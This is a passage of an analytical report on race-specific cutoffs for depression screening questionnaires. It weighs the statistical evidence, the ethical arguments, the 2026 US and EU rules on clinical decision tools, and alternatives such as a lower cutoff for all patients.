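It would also need far more cases than the existing studies have. Researchers would need about 250 depressed people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 85% in one and 75% in the other. If 10% of people are depressed, that means interviewing about 2,500 people per group. Researchers could reduce the number by interviewing a larger share of the high scorers, but a few depressed low scorers might then dominate the results, as happened in London.

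The people who make the diagnoses should not know the questionnaire scores. In London, the people who met to settle diagnoses had access to each woman's answers to the midwives' two questions, which could have influenced them to make diagnoses that matched those answers. Hiding race is harder, since an interviewer can usually see or hear the patient. A second clinician could diagnose from a transcript with racial cues removed, and the researchers could check whether the two diagnoses differed more often for Black patients.

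Studies need to measure income carefully and include both poor and well-off people in each racial group. Otherwise, no statistical adjustment can separate race from poverty. Adjustment can also widen a gap between groups. In the UK Biobank study, Black participants' odds of having a recorded history of depression were about 0.56 times those of White participants. After Ronaldson and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation and physical health, the figure fell to 0.40.

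Researchers should report the risk of depression at each score in each group, not just the "best" cutoffs, and test any proposed cutoff on new patients.

The hardest requirement to meet is an interview that detects depression equally well in every group. Among UK Biobank participants with a history of depression, a short form of the CIDI was less likely to detect it in Black and South Asian participants than in White ones. Sirpal and colleagues used the full CIDI as their reference standard. If it has the same weakness, a larger version of their study would be more precise but would still contain the error. Researchers could look for missed cases by having experienced clinicians reassess some of the people the interview classed as not depressed, including people whose main complaints are physical, and by following them for a year or two.

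## What are the arguments for and against a race-specific cutoff, and do they hold?

The case for a race-specific cutoff doesn't require any belief that race is biological. It rests on four premises:

1. At the same questionnaire score, the chance of depression differs between racial groups.
2. Patients do best when their care follows the best available estimate of their risk.
3. Race adds information about risk that better measures can't supply in time.
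4. Using race in this way does no wrong serious enough to outweigh the benefit.

A large enough study could one day settle the first premise, so it matters whether the other three would then support the conclusion.

### Does the same score mean a different risk?

Two groups will almost certainly differ in their risk of depression at some scores. But moving a cutoff makes sense only if that difference is at least about as large as the change in risk from one extra point on the questionnaire. In the earlier invented example of groups A and B, each extra point multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.4.

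The evidence doesn't show which way the cutoff should move. In the 2023 national survey, 6.5% of Black adults and 9.1% of White adults had had a depressive episode in the past year. If those figures roughly reflect current rates of depression, and the PHQ-9 works identically in both groups, a Black patient has 0.69 times the odds of depression of a White patient with the same score. A score that means a 20% risk for a White patient would then mean about a 15% risk for a Black patient, so the cutoff for Black patients should be roughly one point higher.

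Direct comparisons of people with similar scores, in the National Survey of American Life and among new mothers in Pittsburgh, show slight differences in the opposite direction, but both could be due to chance. A clinic that wanted race-specific cutoffs would not currently know whether to raise or lower the cutoff for Black patients.

The case for using race is stronger in some other illnesses. *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) reports what a panel of 14 experts agreed about race in prediction models. In one of its examples, Black patients with prediabetes are about 35% more likely than White patients with prediabetes to develop diabetes. Doctors often miss illness in disadvantaged patients, which would make the risk in Black patients look too low, so missed diagnoses can't explain the excess.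 In depression, missed diagnoses would produce the lower rate that surveys show in Black adults. The difference in diabetes is therefore probably real, while the difference in depression may not be.

### Should care follow the best estimate of risk?

*Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) gives the fullest defence of using race. In its example, a clinician must choose between two treatments without knowing whether the patient is ill. The clinician knows how common the illness is among patients with the same characteristics, such as age, and can choose whether to include race among them. The clinician aims to maximise each patient's expected health.

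They prove that using race never lowers average expected health, and raises it whenever the best treatment differs between racial groups. A clinician who knows more can always make the same choice as before, and has a reason to change it only when the change helps. The size of the gain is:

average gain = share of patients whose best treatment changes × average benefit to those patients

Among people who score 9 in the example of groups A and B, the risk is 16% in group A, 27% in group B and, with equal numbers in each group, 21.5% overall. The benefit is still 4 and the harm 1, so the risk threshold is again 20%. A clinician who ignores the group follows up everyone, for a net benefit of 7.5 per 100 people, while one who uses it follows up only group B, for a net benefit of 17.5. The gain of 10 comes from sparing the 50 people in group A a follow-up that would, on average, do them more harm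 than good.

The proof applies to any characteristic that predicts illness, so Manski and colleagues want opponents to explain why clinicians may use other characteristics but not race. They list four objections that Manski had examined in earlier work.

Two objections are that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that nobody has shown a causal link between race and the illness. Neither is a good objection to using race for prediction, which needs only a reliable correlation. Poverty is a social condition too, and it predicts many diseases. Manski and colleagues quote a similar point about fracture risk, that patients tend to understate how much they drink but their answers still help predict who will break a bone.

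How long a correlation lasts depends on its cause, though, and racial patterns change, as recent suicide rates show. If we don't understand why race predicts depression, we won't know when a race-specific cutoff has gone out of date.

A third objection is that using race may perpetuate or worsen health inequities. Manski and colleagues reply with a two-period model. In the first period, society can prevent illness, such as through economic policy or laws against discrimination. In the second, a clinician meets patients whose risks already differ because of what society did or failed to do. The clinician still does best by using all the available information, and can campaign for better prevention outside the consulting room.

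They add that identical treatment can widen a gap. In their invented example, Black patients do best on a dose of 4 and White patients on a dose of 2.

| Dose, Black patients | Dose, White patients | Health, Black patients | Health, White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 0 |

Giving everyone the dose that suits White patients triples the gap. A shared dose of 3.5 closes it, but leaves both groups in worse health than their own best doses would. Someone who values equality for its own sake might still prefer 3.5, and Manski and colleagues accept that such preferences can be reasonable. The example shows that equal treatment doesn't always reduce inequality. It doesn't show that a race-specific depression cutoff would reduce inequality, because the doctors in the example know each group's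 best dose.

The last of the four objections is that many people find the use of race offensive. Manski answers that the benefit of leaving race out has to exceed the harm to patient care. That test is reasonable, but its result depends on the size of the harm, and the proof does not show that the harm is large.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, estimated it for three diseases. They took established models that use race, averaged race out of the predictions, and compared the decisions made with and without it. In the table, one unit of net benefit is the benefit of treating or scanning one person who has the disease.

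| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who get the same decision with or without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

The race-blind predictions were badly calibrated for some groups, yet using race added at most 17 units per 10,000 people in any group. The gain is small because using race changes decisions only for people close to the risk threshold, where benefit and harm nearly cancel out.

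Using race matters more when care is scarce. If only people with a heart disease risk above 12% could have statins, many people just below that cutoff would still benefit from them. In that case, using race gained Black patients about 80 units per 10,000, in addition to the roughly 533 they gained without it.

A race-specific PHQ-9 cutoff would change more decisions than race did in these models. In a group where 10% are depressed, lowering the cutoff from 10 to 8 changes the result for about 11% of patients. But the benefit to each of them could still be small, for the same reason.

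Depression also fails to meet a condition of the proof. Manski and colleagues assume that the clinician knows the true risks and that the recorded outcome accurately reflects the patient's health. Suppose people with a certain score have a 26% risk of depression in each of two equal-sized groups, but clinicians recognise every case in one group and only 60% in the other. The recorded risks are then 26% and 15.6%, or 20.8% overall. With a risk threshold of 20%, a race-blind clinic follows up everyone, which is the right decision. A race-aware clinic does not follow up the group with missed diagnoses, and loses 30 units of net benefit for every 100 people in that group.

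Care should follow the best estimate of risk, but an estimate that uses race isn't always the best one. Coots and colleagues caution, about their own results, that a race-aware model can make errors worse where the recorded difference between groups comes from unequal diagnosis.

### Could better measures replace race?

Ladin and colleagues' panel generally disliked using race but did not rule it out. For decisions that a doctor and patient make together, the panel accepted race as an input only if its effect was statistically robust, large enough to change some decisions, and independent of other information the clinic could obtain.

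Race is a crude measure of depression risk because rates among Black Americans differ widely by family origin. The proof by Manski and colleagues also holds only if a clinic puts each patient in the racial category the original researchers would have used. They say a mismatch would need a more complex analysis, which they don't attempt.

Whether there is a better measure than race depends on what race is a proxy for. If Black patients with a given score are more often depressed because of hardship, a clinic could ask about hardship directly. In the study of midlife women, hardship and related factors accounted for the difference between Black and White women's CES-D scores. A question about money takes no longer to answer than a PHQ-9 item, so lack of time is a poor reason to use race instead.

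If the difference comes from how people describe their distress, asking about income won't help. The obvious remedy is to ask about symptoms differently rather than use a race-specific cutoff, because many Black patients won't have the answering habit that the cutoff is meant to correct.

Zink and colleagues argue that including race in a prediction tool can compensate for medical histories that are less complete in one group. This is the best argument for using race, but it is weak for a questionnaire cutoff, because every screened patient answers the same nine items.

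*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) found that adding race to a model improved its calibration and made its errors more equal across groups. Building a separate model for each group brought no further improvement, probably because some groups were small. Small groups are also a problem for race-specific cutoffs if researchers calculate each cutoff only from that group's patients.

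Using measured factors such as income instead of race also has problems. *Governance for anti-racist AI in healthcare* (Fields, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which education and income protected Black Americans' health less than White Americans'. The same income may therefore indicate a different risk in each group, so race could add information even when a clinic knows a patient's income.

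Fields and colleagues conclude instead that psychiatric models should measure the effects of racism directly. They reject race-blind models because these leave out racism, and models with a simple race variable because these treat all Black Americans alike. Exposure to racism varies with class, skin colour, immigration history and whether a person's ancestors were enslaved in America. They suspect that this makes Black patients' health more variable and therefore harder to predict, which they call racial heteroscedasticity. They would replace the race variable with measures of racism-related stress, such as questions about everyday discrimination, and record sources of resilience such as social support.

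They also want Black researchers and patients to help design the models, auditors to check for errors within Black subgroups, and community boards to have the power to reject a model. To show what community involvement can achieve, they cite a substance use programme in Connecticut churches, whose organisers spent nine months talking to residents before designing it. The programme kept 42% of its participants, while reported completion rates in conventional outpatient treatment were 20.4% for Black patients and 14.7% for Latino patients. This is weak evidence, because retention and completion are different measures and the participants may have differed.

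They argue persuasively against relying on the race field. If they are right that Black patients' outcomes are more variable, a race-specific cutoff would not help much, because moving a cutoff doesn't make a score more precise. Their case for using a measure of racism-related stress instead is less complete, because they did not build or test a model that includes one, so nobody knows how much accuracy it would add. Such a measure also wouldn't correct diagnoses that clinicians have missed, and it would depend on patients being willing to tell a clinic about discrimination.

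*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) likewise recommends that clinical tools consider social and environmental factors rather than use race as a proxy for biology. Researchers have not directly compared race with these alternatives for depression screening, so the choice between them is still open. But the burden of proof is on supporters of a race-specific cutoff, who have not shown that race adds anything.

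### Would a race-specific cutoff wrong patients?

Suppose a Black woman and a White woman give identical answers and both score 9, but a nurse calls back only the Black woman. The White woman could complain that the clinic judged her by her group. A common reply is that all screening judges people by groups. A clinic that calls back everyone who scores 10 does so because of the share of people with that score who turn out to be depressed. And if the two women's risks differ, treating them alike ignores that difference.

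That reply shows that group averages are unavoidable, but not that race is an ordinary basis for them. The women chose their answers, which are about their own mood and sleep, while their race is not direct evidence of either. American institutions also have a long record of using race to treat people worse. The health economist Andrew Briggs, whom Manski and colleagues quote, objects that "race is not the same as every other covariate". Ladin and colleagues' panel treated this as a reason for caution that a clear benefit to patients could outweigh. That seems right, though it leaves open how large the benefit must be.

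Another worry is that race-specific cutoffs would encourage people to think of races as biologically different, and there is some evidence for this. *To race or not to race* (Peebles, 2025) cites research in which using racial terms to discuss genetic disease made people more likely to believe that races have distinct inherited natures, a belief associated with racist attitudes. A depression cutoff isn't based on genes, so the effect may be smaller. But people tend to supply a biological explanation when they don't have another one, as the developers of the kidney formula did. A clinician who sees an unexplained different cutoff for Black patients could easily assume the reason is biological.

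There is less evidence about trust. Ladin and colleagues point out that Black patients trust doctors less on average, but know of no direct evidence that using race in predictions reduces trust. Patients are unlikely to react to a practice they haven't heard of, and most of the 23 patients interviewed at a Boston hospital did not know that doctors used race in this way, according to Medical Xpress' *Most patients unaware of how race is used to make risk assessments* (2023).

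Ladin and colleagues recommend telling patients when a model uses their race. Disclosure matters especially for a questionnaire, because the score depends on what patients are willing to report. If Black patients learned that a clinic used a different cutoff for them, some might answer differently, and the cutoff would no longer be right. But the clinic might also gain their trust by finding depression it used to miss. Nobody has tested either possibility.

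The fourth worry is that a race-specific cutoff would build today's inequality into the standard. Clinicians did this with lung tests when they treated Black patients' lower average lung volume as normal. A clinic would do the same with depression if it raised the cutoff for Black patients because hardship had raised their scores, since it would be treating their extra distress as normal. Lowering the cutoff because hardship had raised their risk is different, since it directs more help to the people hardship has harmed.

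Even a well-meant cutoff can outlast its reasons, however, as the long life of the kidney multiplier suggests.

### Diagnosing illness and allocating care

Leaving race out can also be unfair. Basu (2023) argues this from equality of opportunity in *Including race in clinical algorithms can both reduce and increase health inequities*. On this view, society should compensate people for disadvantages outside their control, such as racism or a dangerous neighbourhood. It may accept, and even reward, differences that come from effort between people in the same circumstances.

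Basu distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has an illness now, from prognostic models, which predict what will happen later. In Basu's simulations, race was purely social and stood in for unrecorded disadvantages. Leaving race out of a diagnostic model increased inequity, because the model missed illness that those disadvantages caused.

Whether a prognostic model should include race depends on how an institution allocates care. If the institution wants to help the people with the worst prospects, the model should include race because it helps to identify them. If it wants to give care to the people who will do best with it, including race can add to existing disadvantage. For example, a model used to allocate kidneys to the patients likely to live longest may rank Black patients lower because discrimination has shortened Black people's lives.

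A PHQ-9 screen is diagnostic, so Basu's argument supports using race in it, and also in a suicide model used to offer extra help to people at high risk. The argument would count against using race to reserve a few therapy places for the patients most likely to recover.

The distinction is useful because it separates policies that look alike in a computer program, but it doesn't solve the problem of missed diagnoses. Researchers can check an estimate of kidney function against a direct measurement, but for depression the outcome is an interviewer's or clinician's judgment, which may already be biased. Basu also acknowledges that other ideas of fairness could lead to different recommendations.

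### Keeping or dropping race in medicine

Philosophers disagree more broadly about whether medicine should use racial categories at all. Conservationists want to keep the categories, and eliminativists want to drop them.

Some conservationists, who want to keep race as a category, think it is partly biological and helps doctors find genetic risks. They point to gene variants for illnesses such as cystic fibrosis that are more common in some groups, and they warn that ignoring race would make it easier for researchers to keep studying mostly White people. Others, such as Dorothy Roberts, think race is a political category and want to keep it because it shows how racism affects health. This is a good reason to record race and to check a questionnaire's errors by race, but it is not by itself a reason to give patients different cutoffs.

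Eliminativists reply that both uses preserve a harmful idea. Hochman argues that there are no races, only groups that society has wrongly treated as races, which he would call "racialized" groups. Peebles objects that new labels don't remove the danger, because people can rank ethnic groups or genetic populations just as they have ranked races. Students who learn about populations that resemble races may also think about them the way they think about races.

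Peebles proposes a test based on the virtues of a good clinician, chiefly benevolence, justice and trustworthiness. Under this test, a clinician may use race only if all three of the following conditions hold:

- The clinician or researcher has given proper attention to social causes of the illness, such as poverty and pollution, before or alongside race.
- Race serves a genuine medical purpose better than any less harmful classification would.
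- The use of race breaks no just legal norm.

One objection is that almost any purpose can be served by some other classification, so the test would rule out race entirely. Peebles answers with a study of Down syndrome, in which Pacific Islander mothers aged 40 or over had markedly lower rates than other mothers of that age. The pattern held for both Polynesian and Micronesian women, so dividing the group further would have made the result less useful. Another objection is that clinicians can't be experts on every social cause of disease. Peebles doesn't require them to be, and suggests that a geneticist, for instance, could work with a social epidemiologist.

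The test is useful because people can apply it without first settling what race is. Its weakness is that the result depends heavily on how they interpret words like "proper" and "better", so two conscientious clinicians could disagree about whether a policy passes.

The case against a race-specific depression cutoff is clear, however. The American studies that found low cutoffs in Black mothers could not separate race from poverty, so the cutoff fails the condition on social causes. It also fails the condition on harm unless someone shows that it works better than options such as a lower cutoff for everyone. Peebles accepts that most current uses of race in medicine may be impermissible. A conservationist who follows Peebles would therefore agree with an eliminativist about this cutoff.

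### A lower cutoff and a higher one

A clinic that lowered the PHQ-9 cutoff for Black patients from 10 to 8 would offer more of them an interview, while one that raised it to 12 would withhold the interview from some. Many people would accept the lower cutoff and reject the higher one, although both clinics would treat identical answers differently depending on the patient's race.

The table shows the effect on 1,000 patients, 10% of whom are depressed, using the accuracy that Negeri and colleagues found. The last three columns give the net benefit, counted in false alarms avoided, if finding one case is worth as much as avoiding 4, 10 or 20 false alarms.

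| Change in cutoff | Cases found | False alarms | Case worth 4 | Case worth 10 | Case worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 8 | +7 | +99 | −71 | −29 | +41 |
| From 10 to 12 | −10 | −45 | +5 | −55 | −155 |

The lower cutoff is better only if finding a case is worth more than about 14 false alarms. If it is worth only 4, the higher cutoff is very slightly better than a cutoff of 10. So anyone who prefers the lower cutoff has to justify it by how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

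False alarms and missed cases probably differ in their consequences. A patient who screens positive can decline an interview, but one who screens negative usually doesn't know to ask for one. A careful interviewer can also correct a false alarm, while nobody corrects a missed case if the patient goes home. Black adults with a mental illness are less likely than White adults to receive treatment, so a missed case may stay untreated for longer.

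If lowering the cutoff is a mistake, the clinic can also discover that more easily. A clinic that lowers it from 10 to 8 interviews people who score 8 or 9, learns how many are depressed, and can go back to 10 if too few are. A clinic that raises it to 12 stops interviewing people who score 10 or 11, so it never learns how many cases it is missing.

But Ladin and colleagues say it is a common mistake to assume that directing more care to a group is good for that group. Of the 106 extra people whom the lower cutoff flags, 99 are not depressed. If the interviewer wrongly diagnosed one in ten of those 99, about 10 people would receive a false diagnosis, while at most seven true cases would be found. Some of the misdiagnosed people might then take antidepressants they don't need, or have a psychiatric label in their records for years.

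The harm can be worse for Black patients. Clinicians may mistake a mood disorder for schizophrenia, and Fields and colleagues cite an argument that coercive responses to mental illness in hospitals injure minority patients. Ladin and colleagues give involuntary commitment as an example of a decision in which a patient may want a favourable prediction more than an accurate one. If a positive screen can start a process that ends in commitment, a lower cutoff exposes more patients to that risk as well as offering them help.

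The principle that care should follow risk also supports a higher cutoff whenever a group's risk at a given score is lower, as it would for Black youths on the Children's Depression Inventory. Anyone who accepts only lower cutoffs for Black patients is relying on a different principle, such as giving priority to people whom the health system has neglected. That principle is defensible, but its supporters should argue for it openly and not present the lower cutoff as simply a matter of accuracy.

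The asymmetry is therefore reasonable where a positive screen leads to a voluntary and careful interview. It weakens if the next step is a prescription and may reverse if that step is coercive. Most of the reasons for it apply to patients of any race. A White patient who scores 8 can also decline an interview or go home with a missed depression. These reasons favour a lower cutoff for everyone, unless researchers show that clinics miss more depression among Black patients who score just below 10.

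### Changing the cutoff or changing the diagnosis

A race-specific cutoff changes who gets an interview, but the interviewer still applies the same DSM criterion of at least five symptoms to every patient. A race-specific diagnostic criterion would go further, for example by requiring four symptoms in Black patients and five in White patients.

Manski and colleagues make a similar distinction between prediction and *race-norming*. In prediction, the outcome is defined the same way for everyone and race only helps to estimate how likely it is, whereas in race-norming the definition itself depends on race, as in the National Football League's concussion settlement. They defend using race in prediction, but their proof does not cover race-norming.

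Researchers can use diagnostic interviews to find out whether a cutoff is wrong, for example if a clinic lowers it to 8 and few of the extra patients prove to be depressed. They can't check a race-specific diagnostic criterion this way, because anyone who meets it is depressed by definition. Changing the criterion would also affect insurers, disability assessors and drug trials, which all rely on the diagnosis.

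If a busy doctor skips the interview and prescribes an antidepressant to everyone who scores above the cutoff, a race-specific cutoff works as a race-specific diagnosis. Before setting such a cutoff, a clinic would need to be sure that its clinicians always interview patients who score above it.

Some people who want race-specific cutoffs may actually object to the diagnostic criteria for depression. The DSM requires low mood or loss of interest, and Black participants in the British data were less likely to report these symptoms. A lower PHQ-9 cutoff would send more people with mainly physical symptoms to an interview, but under the DSM criteria the interviewer would have to conclude that they were not depressed. If these people do have a form of depression that the DSM leaves out, psychiatrists should change the criteria for everyone who has it, whatever their race.

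## What do current rules allow, and what could replace a race-specific cutoff?

American law doesn't ban the use of race in clinical tools, but it makes providers responsible for any discrimination that results. In 2026 the federal government narrowed several related rules. A race-specific cutoff now carries more legal risk than a single cutoff for all patients that misses more illness in one group. Several alternatives don't need the patient's race, but researchers have barely tested them for this purpose.

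### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online text of the regulation, defines these tools to include any "automated or non-automated" method that supports clinical decisions. The definition therefore includes both AI models and a paper PHQ-9 with a cutoff. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a law firm's summary, lists screening tools, formulas and calculators among HHS's examples.

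The regulation binds the hospitals, clinics and insurers that use a tool, not the company that built it. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2024), notes that HHS now counts Medicare payments as federal assistance, so any doctor who accepts them must comply.

Since July 2024, these providers have been prohibited from discriminating through their use of a tool. Since May 2025, they have also had to make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of their tools use race or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

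In a letter to providers, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), HHS explained what it considers reasonable. It expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. A provider could ask vendors what inputs a tool uses, test whether the result changes with the patient's recorded race, let staff override the tool, or tell patients about it. HHS calls race "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose.

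The letter uses the old race-adjusted kidney formula as an example. A hospital may keep using it, but must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black don't lose referrals or transplant-list places they would have received if recorded as non-Black.

Any race-specific depression cutoff would be hard to justify under that test. If the cutoff is 12 for Black patients and 10 for everyone else, a Black patient who scores 10 would miss an interview that a White patient with the same score would get. Lowering the cutoff for Black patients to 8 would instead exclude a White patient who scores 8. The kidney example concerns harm to Black patients, but the law protects White patients too. A clinic could reply that it follows up everyone at the same risk of depression, but it would need to show that Black and White patients with the same score have different risks. Nobody has good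 evidence of that yet.

The duty to look for risky tools covers only those with a protected characteristic as an input. It would not have led a hospital to the cost-prediction algorithm that favoured White patients, because that algorithm didn't use race, though the general ban on discrimination would still have applied. In its letter, HHS goes further than the wording about inputs seems to allow by also discussing pulse oximeters, which can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin but don't use race as an input.

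Another provision lets providers take "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome conditions that have limited a racial group's participation in care. Supporters of a lower cutoff for Black patients might rely on it, but they would have to show that the cutoff is nondiscriminatory. A lower cutoff for everyone would fit the wording more easily.

### Changes in 2026

The regulation on decision tools, section 92.210, was still in the federal code on 16 July 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the provisions the court struck down, and HHS confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2026) that the rest of the rule remains in force. The letter is weaker authority. Officials of the previous administration wrote it ten days before they left office, and their successors may interpret "reasonable efforts"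 differently.

In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy, whatever its purpose, harms one group more than another. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, reports that HHS made the change without inviting public comment and with immediate effect. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

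This change makes a shared cutoff of 10 harder to challenge under Title VI, even if it misses more depression in Black patients, because it is a neutral policy. The change does not protect a race-specific cutoff, which treats patients differently by design. Paula Stannard, who directs HHS's civil rights office, said the department would not pressure doctors to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". In September HHS (2026) announced that it had found that Duke University's medical school admissions violated both Title VI and Section 1557. That case concerned applicants, not patients, but it shows that the office still enforces Section 1557.

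It is less clear whether patients can still bring disparate-impact claims under Section 1557 itself. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, says the section follows a disparate-impact model, and CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, notes that plaintiffs have brought such claims. But Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that the same limit applies.

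Hospitals will also find it harder to learn how their predictive software was built and how well it works. From January 2025, certified health record systems that included a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, such as its training data and accuracy, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) shows that the list included any use of specific demographic data or social measures. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, removed this requirement, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) states that most of the new rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027.

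Hospitals will therefore still have to look for tools that use race, while vendors will no longer have to disclose whether their tools use it as a condition of certification. The lack of required disclosure will matter little for the PHQ-9, whose items and scoring anyone can read, but much more for a suicide-prediction model with hundreds of inputs.

### State and European rules

The federal regulation allows state laws that give patients more protection. California's Government Code, for example, bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive state money, and the state's attorney general has opened an inquiry into racial bias in health care algorithms. A hospital group that works in several states may have to meet the strictest of their standards.

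In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data. Organisations may process it only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent and some medical purposes. According to *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity*, an article from AFT, an American union of teachers and health workers, the EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use relevant and representative data, keep records that make mistakes traceable, and allow for human oversight. The Act lets them process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, if other data won't do.

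A paper questionnaire with a fixed cutoff is not an AI system, so the AI Act probably wouldn't apply to a race-specific PHQ-9 cutoff. The data protection rules could still apply, because a clinic would have to record and use each patient's race.

### Criteria for keeping race in a model

A legal tool can still be a bad idea. Were and colleagues recommend including race only when it can make a model fairer and the developers clearly understand what race represents in their data. They advise developers to ask whether the model meets a pressing need of each racial group, and whether one group bears more of the risk while another gets more of the benefit. Developers should also check that racial categories mean the same thing in the clinic as in the training data, and consider whether social measures could supplement or replace race. But Were and colleagues warn that simply deleting race can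 sometimes cause greater harm.

A race-specific PHQ-9 cutoff doesn't meet the condition about understanding, because nobody knows whether race stands for differences in how common depression is, how people answer the questions or how likely they are to be diagnosed. The condition about fairness is harder to apply, because a hospital would first have to choose a definition of fairness.

*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) addresses the executives who buy these tools. It offers criteria for keeping race or ancestry as a model variable, a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase, and sample contract clauses. Its main advice is to set up oversight before using a tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work, and make disparities visible. The contract clauses will become more useful once the federal disclosure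 requirement ends, because a hospital can still refuse to buy a tool whose inputs it can't see. Small clinics have less bargaining power, and Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems. The paper is a viewpoint based on existing frameworks, so it doesn't show that following its advice narrows racial gaps.

### A lower cutoff for everyone

A clinic that wants to find more depression in Black patients could lower the PHQ-9 cutoff for all patients and interview everyone who screens positive. This gives Black patients the same access to an interview that a lower cutoff for them alone would, and the clinic doesn't need to know anyone's race. But the clinic would have to do more interviews.

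In this hypothetical example, a group of clinics screens 10,000 adults, 2,000 of them Black, and considers lowering the cutoff from 10 to 8. Among the other 8,000 patients, 10% are depressed, and the PHQ-9 is as accurate for them as Negeri and colleagues found. The table shows the extra interviews and cases under three assumptions about the Black patients.

| Assumption about Black patients | Extra interviews, lower cutoff for Black patients only | Extra cases | Extra interviews, lower cutoff for everyone | Extra cases |
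|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same base rate and accuracy as others | 212 | 14 | 1,060 | 70 |
| Same base rate, but scores two points too low | 110 | 20 | 958 | 76 |
| Same accuracy, but a base rate of 7% | 214 | 10 | 1,062 | 66 |

If the groups don't differ, each new case takes about 15 interviews to find under either policy. The race-specific policy requires fewer interviews in total only because it leaves out the other 8,000 patients, and it misses 56 cases among them that the universal policy would find.

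The race-specific cutoff has an advantage if Black patients' PHQ-9 scores are two points too low. Finding each new case among them would then take five to six interviews, compared with 15 among other patients. Sensitivity would also be equal, at 85% in both groups. A universal cutoff of 8 would find more cases in both groups but leave sensitivity at 85% for Black patients and 92% for others. But no study has shown that Black Americans' scores are two points too low. The third assumption roughly matches the difference in the 2023 national survey. Under that assumption, the race-specific policy adds interviews in the group where they find the fewest cases, about one for every 22 interviews.

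If the groups don't differ, the universal policy would take about 530 extra hours of staff time, at half an hour per interview. The clinics would already be doing about 2,200 interviews at a cutoff of 10, so their interview workload would rise by nearly half. The increase may be smaller in places where the PHQ-9 produces fewer false positives than it did in the diagnostic studies.

A clinic that can't afford this could have a nurse phone the patients who score 8 or 9 and interview only some of them. But the nurse would have to ask about more than low mood and loss of interest, because the midwives' questions about those two symptoms missed more than half of the estimated cases in the London maternity study.

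### Different questions, scores and interviews

The other alternatives try to correct the cause of a racial difference instead of changing who gets an interview.

| Alternative | What it could fix | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring that corrects for biased items | Bias in a few items | Needs each patient's race and special scoring | Large effect on a children's questionnaire, little to correct in the PHQ-9 |
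| Questions about physical symptoms and irritability | Depression without reported sadness | More false alarms in people with other illnesses | Suggestive British survey data |
| Cultural Formulation Interview | Missed or mistaken diagnoses | Clinicians' time | Mostly ratings of how useful and practical it is |
| Social measures | Risks for which race is a proxy | A few sensitive questions | Social factors explained one racial gap in CES-D scores |

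Bias-corrected scoring uses the items that work the same way in every group to place all patients on a common scale. It then estimates, separately for each group, how each biased item relates to that scale. A patient's final score depends on these estimates and therefore on the patient's recorded race. This is a race adjustment, so an American clinic that used it would have the same legal duties as one with a race-specific cutoff.

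Dropping the biased items for everyone avoids that problem. In the Hong Kong diabetes study, the CES-D worked slightly better without its four positive items. But a clinic that shortens a questionnaire needs a new cutoff and can't directly compare new scores with old ones.

The PHQ-9 already has questions on sleep, energy and appetite, so additional ones would have to cover symptoms such as pain or irritability. Under the DSM, irritability can replace low mood in children and adolescents but not in adults, so an irritable adult could screen positive on a longer form and still not qualify for a diagnosis. The extra questions would help more if they led some patients who play down their sadness to talk about it.

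A clinic could also ask these questions without adding the answers to the total, which would avoid inflating the scores of people who are tired or in pain from another illness. The same approach makes sense for questions about discrimination, which Fields and colleagues want psychiatric models to include. If those answers were added, the total would partly measure how other people treat the patient. The interviewer could instead use them as background to help understand why a patient is distressed or reluctant to trust the clinic.

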